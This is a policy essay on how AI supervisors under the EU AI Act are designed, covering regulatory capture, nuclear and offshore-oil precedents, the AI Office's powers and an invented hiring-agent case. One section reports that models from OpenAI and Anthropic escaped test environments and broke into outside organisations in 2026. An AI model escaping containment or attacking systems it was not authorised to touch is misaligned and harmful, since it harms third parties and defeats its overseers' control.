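CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) concludes from comparisons of this kind that the effect varies by agency. One likely reason the SEC and the patent office differ is that leniency is easier to see at the SEC. An SEC lawyer fights in court against the kind of firm that might hire her, and being lenient there would make her less attractive to employers. A patent examiner can favour an applicant by granting a patent, which attracts little attention, and the applicant has no reason to complain.

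An AI supervisor does both kinds of work. A contested fine for a large software company resembles an SEC case, but Poland's binding individual opinions are much closer to patents. A company asks a question, one official may draft the answer, and a generous answer pleases everyone involved. The act in Dziennik Ustaw requires the commission to publish its opinions with names and trade secrets removed. Outsiders can check whether the reasoning is consistent, but not whether an official was generous to a company that later hired her. The commission could check this itself if it recorded who drafted each opinion.

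Poland's conflict-of-interest rules mainly apply to people while they are in post. Article 36 forbids commission members and the ministry unit's staff to own shares in supervised companies, sit on their boards or work for them, but it sets no waiting period after they leave. A general Polish law from 1997 makes some officials wait a year before joining a company whose case they helped decide, but it mainly covers senior officials. A long waiting period for engineers would make recruitment even harder at the pay Poland can afford. A less restrictive rule would take officials off a company's cases as soon as they start discussing a job with it.

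### Outlook and information

Officials can favour a company without expecting anything from it. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) treats the evidence on departing SEC enforcement staff as inconclusive and focuses on a different risk. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, the concern in this line of research is that SEC division heads may expose the agency to the cultural biases of the firms they move between.

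ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, found that SEC enforcement lawyers rarely work for firms that sue companies on behalf of shareholders, either before or after their time at the agency. None of the enforcement lawyers it identified in 2015 left for traditional work of that kind. Only five of those identified in 2019 had done it before, and as of January 2020 none of the division's upper or middle managers had. A lawyer whose colleagues all come from defence firms and expect to join one will probably see the defence's view of a case as common sense.

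AI supervisors could easily end up in the same position, because most people who can test a large AI system learned to do so in companies or in university laboratories that work closely with companies. Few have worked for a trade union or advised rejected job applicants. A supervisor can partly correct this by hiring a few people who have, and by sending its engineers to meet the people a system affects.

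Most evidence on AI companies' influence concerns the people who write the rules, because supervisors have decided too few cases to study. Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts in 2024 how the industry influences policy, mainly in the United States. Fifteen named agenda-setting, 13 direct advocacy, 10 influence over academic researchers, and nine control of information. These opinions do not measure influence, but they suggest that supervisors should worry about more than lobbying.

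In 2023 *Time* magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had privately urged EU officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves. The final act did not classify them that way. As with the delay, it is hard to say how much OpenAI influenced the result, since others had argued for the same thing. According to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, the digital industry was spending about €151 million a year lobbying the EU by 2025, up from €113 million in 2023.

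Technical standards may give companies a less visible form of influence. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55 per cent of the 143 members of JTC 21, the committee that drafts European AI standards, worked for companies or consultancies. A high-risk system that meets an official European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, so supervisors will judge many products by tests that the industry's employees helped to write. The committee needs those people because few others know how to test such systems, and a company may well want a strict standard that a weaker competitor cannot meet. But a supervisor with no engineers will struggle to notice when a standard tests the wrong thing.

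### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan's nuclear safety agency is the best-known example of a technical supervisor inside a ministry that promoted the industry it supervised. It belonged to the economy and industry ministry until 2012. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament's inquiry concluded in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made and called the relationship between the regulators and the operators a typical case of regulatory capture. It also found that the regulators knew less than the companies they supervised.

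Japan already had the kind of separate commission that people often say would have done better than the safety agency, but it depended on the industry for its reasoning. The five experts on the Nuclear Safety Commission sat outside the industry ministry, which promoted nuclear power, and reviewed the agency's work. According to the inquiry, the commission concluded in the early 1990s that plants need not prepare for a long loss of all electric power, and then asked the operators to write the justification. Such a loss later destroyed the reactors at Fukushima.

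In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a five-member commission attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints the members with parliament's consent, and nobody may instruct them on their decisions. In March 2014 the authority absorbed the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, a separate body of technical experts that had supported the old agency, and gained several hundred in-house specialists. Japan also barred the authority's officials, in principle, from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, so that they would have no reason to favor a future employer there.

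The new authority has been much stricter. It made operators bring existing reactors up to new standards before restarting them, and in November 2024 it refused a restart for the first time, because the operator could not rule out an active fault under a reactor at Tsuruga. During that review the authority discovered that the operator had rewritten geological records. The authority's own experts could catch this, but they still relied on the operator for the data.

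The old ties did not disappear either. Most of the authority's first staff came from the safety agency it replaced. In 2022 it emerged that its officials had met industry ministry officials several times about a government plan to let reactors run beyond 60 years, before the commissioners had taken up the question. In February 2023 the commissioners approved their part of the plan by four votes to one. The dissenter, Akira Ishiwatari, objected that no new scientific finding justified the change. The vote put his objection on the public record, whereas a single head would have had little reason to publish a dissenting view. But by then the staff had been talking to the ministry for months.

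It is hard to say how much of the stricter supervision came from the commission's form, because Parliament changed the safety law at the same time to apply new standards to old reactors. The operators had also lost the public's trust, and local governments and courts had become more willing to block restarts. A reformed unit inside the ministry would have faced some of that pressure too.

### Offshore oil and a split that kept the same minister

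The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Department of the Interior, enforced safety rules on offshore drilling and collected oil and gas revenues from the same companies. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), the well released about 4.9 million barrels of oil, and a month after the spill the department decided to split up the agency. By October 2011 separate bodies handled revenue, leasing and safety.

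All three stayed inside the same department, under a secretary responsible for both oil production and safety. The government also tightened its drilling rules and set out to hire more inspectors, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of the split. In February 2016 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the new safety bureau had made limited progress on long-standing weaknesses in how it investigated accidents and enforced the rules.

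Researchers disagree about whether the industry had captured the agency. Shapiro, in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, treats the spill as one of the easier cases of capture to diagnose, because the agency failed badly to protect the public and the companies had considerable influence over it. Carrigan, who has studied agencies that combine regulation with other tasks, argues that the agency largely did what Congress, successive presidents and much of the public wanted, which was more domestic oil. The agency's failure does not excuse the companies. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fossil Fuel Industry Exploits Regulatory Agency* criticizes the agency severely, but it also quotes the national inquiry's finding that industry management was the clear root cause.

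I find Carrigan's account the more worrying for AI. Putting safety and revenue in separate offices can stop a single office from trading one off against the other, but it does little about a government that wants the industry to grow and appoints the heads of both.

A regulator can lose its duty to promote an industry and still depend on that industry. In 1996 Congress removed the US Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote aviation, but the agency continued to let manufacturers' employees do much of the safety certification on its behalf, because they had the expertise. In 2017 it approved the Boeing 737 MAX without fully understanding flight-control software that later contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people.

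### France brings its experts inside

France's nuclear safety authority, headed by five commissioners, had about 500 staff and got much of its technical advice from a separate public institute with about 1,700. On 1 January 2025 France merged them into one authority, still headed by a commission. The government wanted faster reviews as it prepared to build new reactors. Parliament had dropped the merger in 2023 but passed it in 2024, and many of the institute's staff opposed it.

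Before the two bodies merged, the institute could publish a technical opinion that the commissioners then had to answer, and everyone could see where the decision departed from it. To keep some of this useful check, the merger law requires the new authority to separate the people who do the technical assessment from those who prepare the decision. They now share an employer, though, and it is too early to tell whether the experts will be as frank. If reviews get faster, the merger will be only one possible reason, because the state also took full ownership of the main operator, EDF, in 2023 and has pushed its reactor programme hard.

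Japan gained from bringing experts inside because its old regulators had too little knowledge of their own. France already had plenty of expertise, and bringing experts inside may have reduced open disagreement. Nearly all AI supervisors today lack expertise, as Japan's old regulators did, so they need their own engineers before they need a second institute to challenge those engineers' work.

### Told to promote and to police

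Poland's arrangement looks more like Japan's old one than like either reform, since its commission relies on staff inside a ministry that promotes AI. The commission itself must also promote the industry. Three of its 17 tasks in Article 6 of the act concern innovation or competitiveness, including an annual publication of good examples of companies and public bodies using AI. In Germany, the title of the law published in the Bundesgesetzblatt covers both market surveillance and the promotion of innovation. Under section 12, the Bundesnetzagentur trains small companies, connects AI businesses and researchers with one another, and helps write standards.

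This support for companies is still far from an industrial policy, and EU law requires some of it, including at least one regulatory sandbox in every member state. A sandbox can teach a supervisor a lot, because companies bring unfinished products and engineers who can explain them. Guidance for small companies also prevents some breaches that would otherwise go undetected.

Under the AI Act, an authority cannot fine a company for breaches of the act if the company followed the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. If the product later goes wrong, officials may have to admit that their own advice was poor in order to act against it. The Japanese inquiry described a similar problem, in which regulators were reluctant to write new rules after committing themselves to the idea that the plants were safe. An authority can reduce the risk by keeping its sandbox staff off later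 investigations of the same companies, which is easier for a large regulator like the Bundesnetzagentur than for Poland's unit.

Some rules also favour companies when a supervisor does nothing. Under section 14 of the German law, a company that wants to test a high-risk system in real conditions outside a sandbox must submit a plan, which counts as approved if the authority does not reply within 30 days. EU law allows this rule, and Poland's individual opinions work similarly. An understaffed supervisor can therefore produce the same results as a captured one, even if all its officials are honest. Counting the approvals granted by silence would be a simple way to detect this.

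Governments have their own interest in AI companies. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act and proposed self-regulation instead. Mistral, France's leading model maker, had campaigned against the rules, and its advisers included Cédric O, the country's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022. The three governments failed to keep the rules out, but governments that take a company's side in negotiations over the law also appoint the officials who will enforce it and set their budgets, and France plans to use a ministry directorate as coordinator.

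A government may also make or use the product. Poland's digital ministry has paid for the development of PLLuM, a family of Polish-language models, and planned to use it for an assistant in the government's app for citizens. If the ministry counts as the maker of both the model and the assistant, the AI Office supervises the assistant. Otherwise Poland's commission does, and the ministry's own employees would inspect the ministry's assistant. Germany's finance ministry can take over cases about its own tax authorities.

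Carpenter and Moss's definition covers capture by the regulated industry, though they accept that other regulated groups can capture a regulator too. A ministry that uses AI easily counts as such a group, because the act regulates it as a deployer. A ministry that only wants the industry to do well is harder to include, since elected governments are entitled to want that. I think its influence becomes capture when it gets the supervisor to ignore a breach of the law, but not when it persuades parliament to change the law.

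### Are several members harder to capture?

The case for a commission is that a company would find it harder to capture than an agency with a single head. If a company has a 20 per cent chance of winning over any one official, it has a 20 per cent chance of controlling the single-headed agency. On a seven-member commission, it has only about a 3 per cent chance of winning over the four members it needs, assuming its chances with each are independent.

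Poland's commission has less protection than that because the chair appoints both deputies. If the deputies always vote with the chair, a company that wins over the chair needs only one of the four outside members, and its chance of winning the vote rises to about 12 per cent. If the members always follow the ministry unit's advice, a company with a 20 per cent chance of winning over the unit has the same chance of winning the vote, however many members there are. Japan's old Nuclear Safety Commission had five members, but the operators did not need to win them over one by one, because the commission asked the operators to supply its reasons.

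A company may not need the members' votes. In Poland, the ministry's employees lead the inspections, and the members cannot rule on a case that the ministry unit never brings to them. A commission could guard against this by letting any member demand an investigation and by having the staff report every complaint they close without one. Outside members would be well placed to use the right to demand an investigation. The member from the financial supervisor, for example, might hear about a bank's faulty credit software from her colleagues there before anyone at the ministry does.

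A commission's votes also show who decided what, which can help outsiders spot signs of capture. Carpenter and Moss mention a commissioner at the US telecoms regulator who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, took a senior job with a regulated company. This does not prove that the job influenced the votes, but the public could at least ask whether it did. Poland's commission votes openly, but the act requires the minutes of its meetings to record only the participants, the agenda and the decisions. Outsiders will be able to compare a member's votes with their later career only if the commission's own rules add individual votes to the minutes and the commission publishes them.

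## Oversight of the most capable models from inside the executive

The AI Office, which is part of a government department, has the hardest technical job under the AI Act. It supervises the companies that make the most capable models, along with the chatbots and other products those companies build on them. National supervisors can leave questions about how a model works internally to the AI Office, which has no other body to refer them to.

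### An office that is legally the Commission

The Commission created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). The AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, defines the office as a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to the office as a reference to the Commission. The office therefore cannot impose a fine, sign a contract or appear in court in its own name.

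The European AI Office's officials belong to DG CONNECT, the European Commission's digital department, which works under Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. In competition and platform cases, officials prepare a fine and the commissioners adopt it together, after delegating many of the earlier steps. AI cases will probably follow the same pattern. A fine on a model maker would then formally be a collegial decision, but most of the commissioners would know the case only from one department's brief, so their vote would add political authority and very little technical checking.

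The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, so a French minister cannot order the AI Office to be lenient with Mistral. But the treaties do not separate the office from the Commission's trade and industrial policy aims. The AI Act gives the head of the office no fixed term, and Article 70 requires only national authorities to be independent. The Commission pressed Italy on the independence of its AI authorities, but the AI Office itself answers to a commissioner whose job includes helping Europe's technology industry grow.

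The office has the same mix of tasks. Of the six units listed in the European Commission's *European AI Office*, only "Regulation and Compliance" and "AI Safety" mainly supervise. The others deal with research, innovation, health and the social benefits of AI. The 2026 reform added another task of this kind by letting the office run an EU-level sandbox, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports. An office this size will find it hard to keep sandbox staff off later investigations of the same companies.

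### The people who test models

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff. About half worked in two units, with 38 in the safety unit and 34 in regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

Only some of the European Commission's AI Office staff do technical work on models. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen told the European Parliament the safety unit had more than 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That suggests between 20 and 40 technical people to cover all the advanced models on the European market. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, although it has no law to enforce.

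Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described the causes of the office's hiring difficulties in autumn 2025. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, and the pay scales leave little room to bargain. Staff must be EU citizens, and the Commission tries to balance the 27 nationalities. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs meanwhile. At least two people left for the British institute that year. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce its choice, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, until 31 July 2026.

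In November 2025 the AI Office wanted 53 more people, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. By July 2026 the Commission had proposed 38, which still depended on the 2027 EU budget. Even if all 38 joined the two supervisory units, those units would have 110 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has argued that they need at least 200.

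Outside experts fill part of the gap. The scientific panel has 60 members, most of them academics, and can alert the office to systemic risks. In July the European Commission (2026) also promised to help set up an EU capacity for evaluating models, which would support the office's regulatory work. When the Commission hires an expert to test a model, it must consider any contract the expert had with an AI company in the previous 12 months. This sensible rule may exclude many of the people who know how to test these models, because the companies are the main customers for such tests.

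### Two sets of powers

The AI Office has different powers over a model than over a system built on it. A complaint about ChatGPT could therefore lead to two procedures against OpenAI.

| | Models | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Main articles | 91 to 93 and 101 | 75a to 75c |
| Getting evidence | Documents; access to the model | Documents and data; remote or on-site inspections |
| Settling a case | Binding commitments | Binding commitments |
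| Largest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same for most breaches, and more for banned practices |
| Daily penalties | None | Up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover |

For AI systems, the office can make a simple request for information, which a company may decline, or require the information by formal decision. It can order a company to keep documents and explain how a system works. If national law requires a court's permission for an inspection, the judge may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive but may not demand the office's case file.

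A company under investigation can offer commitments, which the office can make binding before closing the case. If the company breaks them, the office can reopen the case and fine the company. If the office does not make any commitments binding, it sends preliminary findings, hears the company's reply, and then decides and publishes its decision, as it must. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it can also reclaim the cost of its work on confirmed breaches. Fines go to the general EU budget, so the office does not gain financially from higher fines.

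Daily penalties are meant for companies that would rather pay a single fine than comply. For a company with yearly sales of €20 billion, or about €55 million a day, the ceiling would be around €2.7 million a day. At that rate, the penalties would exceed the €600 million maximum for an ordinary fine after a little over seven months.

The office's strongest tool for overseeing models is technical access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves), its source code, and access to the computers that run it. The office's testers can inspect and change the model's internal state as it runs, and can get as much access as the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make a company switch off logs that would show what the testers did, because the company could otherwise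 learn the tests and prepare its next model to pass them.

The same regulation lets the Commission issue emergency orders before it formally opens a case. If there is a threat of serious damage and initial evidence suggests a breach, it can keep a model off the market. This power matters more for models than for most products, because a developer can release a model to millions of users in a day.

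Oddly, the office can search a company's premises in a case about a chatbot, but not in a case about the model the chatbot runs on. In a model case, it can get the weights but may struggle to find an internal email in which an engineer warned that a test was unsafe.

### The first cases

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. The Commission's enforcement powers over models took effect the following weekend, on 2 August.

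The AI Office did not open a formal case at once. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical talks with companies the office's first tool of choice, with formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, which the office found insufficient. It then sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

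Virkkunen described the requests on 9 October without naming the companies. The requests went to makers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. On the same day, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, and Virkkunen maintained that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

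By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or slip to January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU.

The companies' best defence is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that it covers both incidents because they happened during tests. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's servers is plainly operating in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and neither company intended its agent to attack outsiders.

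Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It makes companies assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. Makers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission while they are still developing them, so some duties begin before release. A company that already sells one advanced model could also owe the EU a sound risk assessment that covers how it tests that model, or perhaps the next one. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to meet this duty.

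The outcome may depend on whether the models in the tests were already on sale in the EU. If they were, the exemption gives the companies little help. If they were not, the Commission would have to persuade the Court of Justice, which can cancel or change a fine, that the word "development" outweighs a broad exemption for testing. The companies have a fair point that lawmakers wanted to leave research alone. But on the companies' reading, the AI Office could not act on unsafe tests of an unreleased model even after an agent had harmed people outside the laboratory.

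Taking two months to send formal questions and another two to read the answers is ordinary for an enforcement case, though it looks slow when an agent can break into a company in hours. The office had held its powers for only ten weeks when the requests became public. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, and that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The October requests concentrate on those companies.

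### What platform cases suggest about speed and pressure

The Commission already has a similar role as the enforcer of the Digital Services Act, whose duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calls the cases under that act the closest precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months and soon opened others, but it imposed no fines in the first year.

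The first fine came in December 2025, when the Commission fined X €120 million, almost two years after opening the case. It fined Temu €200 million in May 2026, about 19 months after opening that case (Eunews, 2026). The Commission moved much faster over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. It opened that case in April 2024, and 105 days later TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards scheme from the EU.

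TikTok could easily give up one feature of one app, which may explain why it agreed so quickly. A model maker might agree just as quickly to better isolation for its tests, so commitments could suit the cases now under way. If a company contests every step, a two-year case would probably outlast the model it concerns. The AI Office also starts with less than the platform team, which Christoph notes had a larger staff and years of experience in competition law.

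The same record shows how foreign governments apply pressure. In September 2025 the Commission delayed a competition fine on Google after its trade commissioner objected, while the EU was waiting for the United States to cut tariffs on European cars. It announced the €2.95 billion fine within days. After the Commission fined X, the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the platform law, from entering the country. In July 2026, when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate digital markets law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price".

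In these cases pressure delayed a decision at most, and the Commission still imposed the fines. However, these cases all reached a decision. If officials never opened a case for fear of tariffs, or reduced a fine before the commissioners saw it, there would be no public trace. The Google delay became known through a leak. Washington has at least as strong a motive to apply pressure in an AI case, since most of the leading models are American.

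### A separate European body

The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the AI Act would have made the AI Office an independent EU body with its own legal personality, although national authorities would have done most of the enforcement. The final act left the office inside the Commission and gave it much stronger powers over models.

The best argument for a separate body is the Google delay. A trade commissioner who objects to a fine is one of the commissioners who adopt it. An agency with a protected head, or a commission whose members vote in public, could issue its decision without asking trade officials, who could still object, but only from outside. A separate body would also have no duty to help AI companies grow unless lawmakers gave it one.

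A separate EU agency would probably not recruit better than the Commission. EU agencies mostly hire under the same staff rules and pay scales, and Britain's institute recruited its experts while part of a ministry. Either design would recruit better if it could pay more and hire non-Europeans.

The law is a more serious obstacle. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice limited how far EU institutions can delegate discretionary powers to outside bodies. The Court relaxed this limit in 2014, when it let the EU's financial markets authority restrict certain trades under precise conditions. That authority also supervises credit rating agencies directly and can fine them, so an AI agency with clearly defined powers is possible. But a decision to keep a powerful model off the market involves a broad judgement about risk, the kind of discretion that is hardest to delegate.

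An agency would also take time to set up. The Commission proposed a new anti-money-laundering authority in 2021, and the authority will not directly supervise its first banks until 2028. On the same schedule, an AI agency proposed next year would take its first cases in 2034.

National governments might gain influence too. At the financial markets authority, the heads of national regulators vote on the main decisions. An AI agency built the same way would include nominees of the governments that opposed binding rules for models in 2023, and those nominees might be freer than commissioners to defend a national company.

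The case for a unit inside the Commission rests on the Commission's legal and political resources. Christoph estimates that a 3 per cent fine on Alphabet would exceed €9 billion, and a company facing such a fine will contest every step. The Commission has lawyers who have fought such cases for decades. It also negotiates trade for the whole EU, so it can respond with its own measures if a foreign government threatens it, whereas a small agency could only ask the Commission to defend it. Central enforcement also avoids the slow and uneven results that 27 separate authorities have produced in data protection.

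That same weight also makes a bargain possible, because a body that can offer lower fines in return for lower tariffs may do so. Lawmakers could reduce this risk without a new agency by requiring the AI Office to publish its technical assessment of a model, with trade secrets removed, before the commissioners vote on any penalty. The commissioners could still be lenient for trade reasons, but they would have to do so in public.

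### Why American bills choose a department

The closest American counterpart to the AI Office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department's standards agency. It tests advanced models by agreement with their makers and cannot fine anyone. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary renamed it and made resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology one of its tasks. Congress did not have to vote on the change, and a body with its own statute would have been harder to redirect.

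By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's article "The strongest AI bills yet". All three would place a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none is law. They are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model; the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside the companies; and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act.

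Practical reasons probably explain the choice of department. The federal government's model testers already work there, and so do the officials who control exports of advanced chips. A new commission would have to start from nothing. The commission form would also no longer guarantee independence, because the Supreme Court's June ruling lets the president dismiss the members of ordinary regulatory commissions.

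The Commerce Department has the same conflict that Japan's industry ministry had with nuclear power, because its main purpose is to promote American business. Under a bill like Schiff's, a secretary whom the president can dismiss at any time could hold up one company's model and approve a rival's. A commission's members would be almost as easy to replace, but a dissenting member could at least publish her reasons before she was replaced. All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, so a state could still act against a company that the department had spared.

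## One investigation followed through three designs

The AI Act gives every national supervisor the same powers over a hiring tool, so the designs differ only in how well a supervisor could use those powers. No authority has yet finished a case of this kind, because the main requirements for hiring software start in December 2027. The case below is invented and set in 2028.

In January a national software firm with 180 employees and yearly sales of €40 million launches an agent that reads job applications, sends applicants written questions and issues rejections without a person checking them. The agent runs on a general-purpose model that the firm licenses from another company. A supermarket chain uses the agent for all its shops. On 14 March the model's maker updates the model, and in the same week the firm edits the agent's standing instructions. Before these changes, the agent passed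 29 per cent of women and 30 per cent of men on to an interview. Afterwards it passes on only 20 per cent of women, because it now treats career gaps as a sign of unreliability, and many of those gaps are parental leave.

If the firm had started selling the agent before December 2027, the exemption for older systems would cover it, and lawyers could argue for months about whether another company's model update had ended the exemption.

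Three supervisors could receive this case:

- a ministry unit under a minister who also promotes business, as in Hungary;
- a seven-member commission whose staff work for a ministry, as in Poland;
- a single-headed agency that employs its own engineers and statisticians, which no member state quite has.

The example also assumes that neither ministry has an engineer who can test a model. This assumption favours the agency, but whether a ministry has such engineers depends as much on money as on legal form, as Britain's AI Security Institute shows.

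The table shows what is most likely to delay each supervisor. Political exposure means that the person who makes a decision could lose support or come under pressure from someone powerful because of it.

| Step | Time limit in the Act | Ministry unit | Commission with borrowed staff | Agency with its own experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report (Article 73) | 15 days to report, 7 to respond | Political exposure | Time | Time |
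| Complaint (85) | None | Political exposure | Political exposure | Time |
| Documents, data and interface (74(12)) | None | Skill | Skill | Law |
| Source code (74(13)) | None | Skill | Skill | Law |
| Information about the model (75(3)) | 30 days | Skill | Skill | Time |
| Corrective order (79) | At most 15 working days to comply | Political exposure | Time | Law |
| Fine (99) | None | Political exposure | Political exposure | Law |
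| Appeal | Left to national law | Law | Law | Law |

### The report and the complaint

Unlawful discrimination can be a "serious incident" because the Act's definition, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The firm must report the incident as soon as it sees a likely link to the agent, and no later than 15 days after the firm or the supermarket becomes aware of it. If the supermarket's personnel manager notices the pattern on 10 April, the report is due by 25 April. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement, which this might be if the agent rejected women in several countries. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

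Those seven days suit a ministry or an agency, where one person can sign a letter, whereas a commission has to assemble a quorum or let its staff act in its name.

A firm that believes the rejected women were weaker candidates will report nothing, so the case may well start with a complaint. Article 85 lets anyone complain. Article 86 also gives a rejected applicant the right to have the supermarket explain what part the agent played in the decision, and that explanation may be her first real evidence.

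The Act sets no deadline for dealing with a complaint, so officials in the ministry unit who know that their minister wants the firm to grow can leave it unanswered without breaking any rule. In the commission, the outside members might object to a delay if they hear of it. In the agency, a delay is more likely to come from workload. Its few engineers also have a credit-scoring case and a faulty exam-marking tool to deal with, so the agency has to prioritize.

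The national equality body can make a complaint harder to ignore. Under Article 77 it can obtain the firm's documents through the supervisor. If the documents do not settle whether the agent discriminated, the body can ask the supervisor to test the agent, and the supervisor must organise the test within a reasonable time. Every member state has named bodies with this right, according to the Future of Life Institute. The right is most useful when a ministry is reluctant to act, though "reasonable time" leaves some room for delay.

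### Documents, data and source code

All three supervisors can demand the firm's technical documents, its training and test data and, where appropriate, remote access to the agent through a programming interface. The documents show that the firm tested the agent only in December, on the old version of the model. A lawyer could spot that gap, but working out what changed the agent's behaviour takes an experiment.

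An engineer could write 2,000 invented applications in pairs that are identical except that one mentions parental leave. She would run them through four set-ups, combining the old and new model with the old and new instructions. If paired applications get different results only with the new model, under either set of instructions, the update caused the fault. If they get different results only with the new instructions, under either model, the firm's own edit did. If they get different results only when both changes are present, neither company's tests alone would have found the fault.

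The experiment needs the old model, which its maker may have switched off by then. Under Article 73, the firm must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the agent in a way that could hide the causes, but this rule does not bind the model's maker. The firm also cannot hand over the general-purpose model's training data, because it does not hold that data. These legal limits are the agency's main ones at this stage.

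The other two supervisors have to find a tester first. If hiring one takes three months from early May, the work starts in August. The supermarket has to keep the agent's logs for only six months, so from 14 September it could lawfully delete the first records made after the update. Any official can prevent that by asking for copies in the first letter, which takes foresight but no technical skill. A commission like Poland's might find a tester sooner at one of the ministry's research institutes, if the institute has someone free.

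The agency can get access to source code only when documents and tests have not settled whether the agent complies. To show this, it can present its experiment and point to what the experiment left unexplained. An authority that has run no tests will struggle to meet the condition, so a shortage of engineers is also a legal obstacle. The firm may also argue that its instructions to the model count as source code, since they could be most of what it wrote itself, and the Act does not settle whether they do.

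### Thirty days for an answer about the model

Suppose the old model is gone and the firm knows only what was in its supplier's release notes. The supervisor can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to answer, but only after making "all appropriate efforts" to get the information itself. It should therefore write to the firm and the model's maker early and keep the letters.

The AI Office judges what is relevant, so a vague question is likely to get a vague answer. If asked why the model changed, it could send a copy of the release notes. An engineer would ask for the maker's test results, from before and after the change, on judging people from written records. The engineer would also ask whether the maker still holds the March version and could reopen access to it for six weeks. Article 88 also lets a national authority ask the Commission to use its powers over the model, for example to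 evaluate it, but that request has no deadline.

The agency could use the 30 days to prepare the rest of its case. It may not need the reply before it acts against the firm, because the firm is responsible for its own agent, regardless of who made the model. The Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, and the firm never looked at the results after the update. It also gave no one at the supermarket a practical way to check a rejection. The model's history matters more for choosing a remedy and for deciding whether the AI Office should open its own case.

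### Ordering a correction

The authority must normally give the firm at least 10 working days to reply before it orders anything. Its order then gives the firm at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the agent. If the agency writes to the firm on Monday 29 May, it can issue the order on 12 June, and the firm must comply by 3 July. If the agency waited for the AI Office's answer first, the firm's deadline would move to about 7 August.

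Three weeks is very little time to replace a model and test the result, so the firm would more likely put a person in charge of every rejection or suspend the agent. Either would protect applicants while the engineers worked out a proper repair.

A ministry lawyer could draft the same order from the gap in the firm's documents. The ministry unit's obstacle at this stage is political, because the minister has to take a national firm's main product off the market and the firm's 180 employees are voters. Lack of skill becomes a problem again afterwards, when the firm reports that it has fixed the agent and nobody in the ministry can check. The commission has to circulate a draft, hear the firm and assemble its members, and one of them may ask for a second opinion that the staff have no time to get. The agency's head can decide quickly but needs an order that will survive in court.

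If the firm does not comply, the authority must ban or restrict the agent in its own country and notify the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and other states must take suitable measures too. If someone objects, the Commission decides within six months of the original notice.

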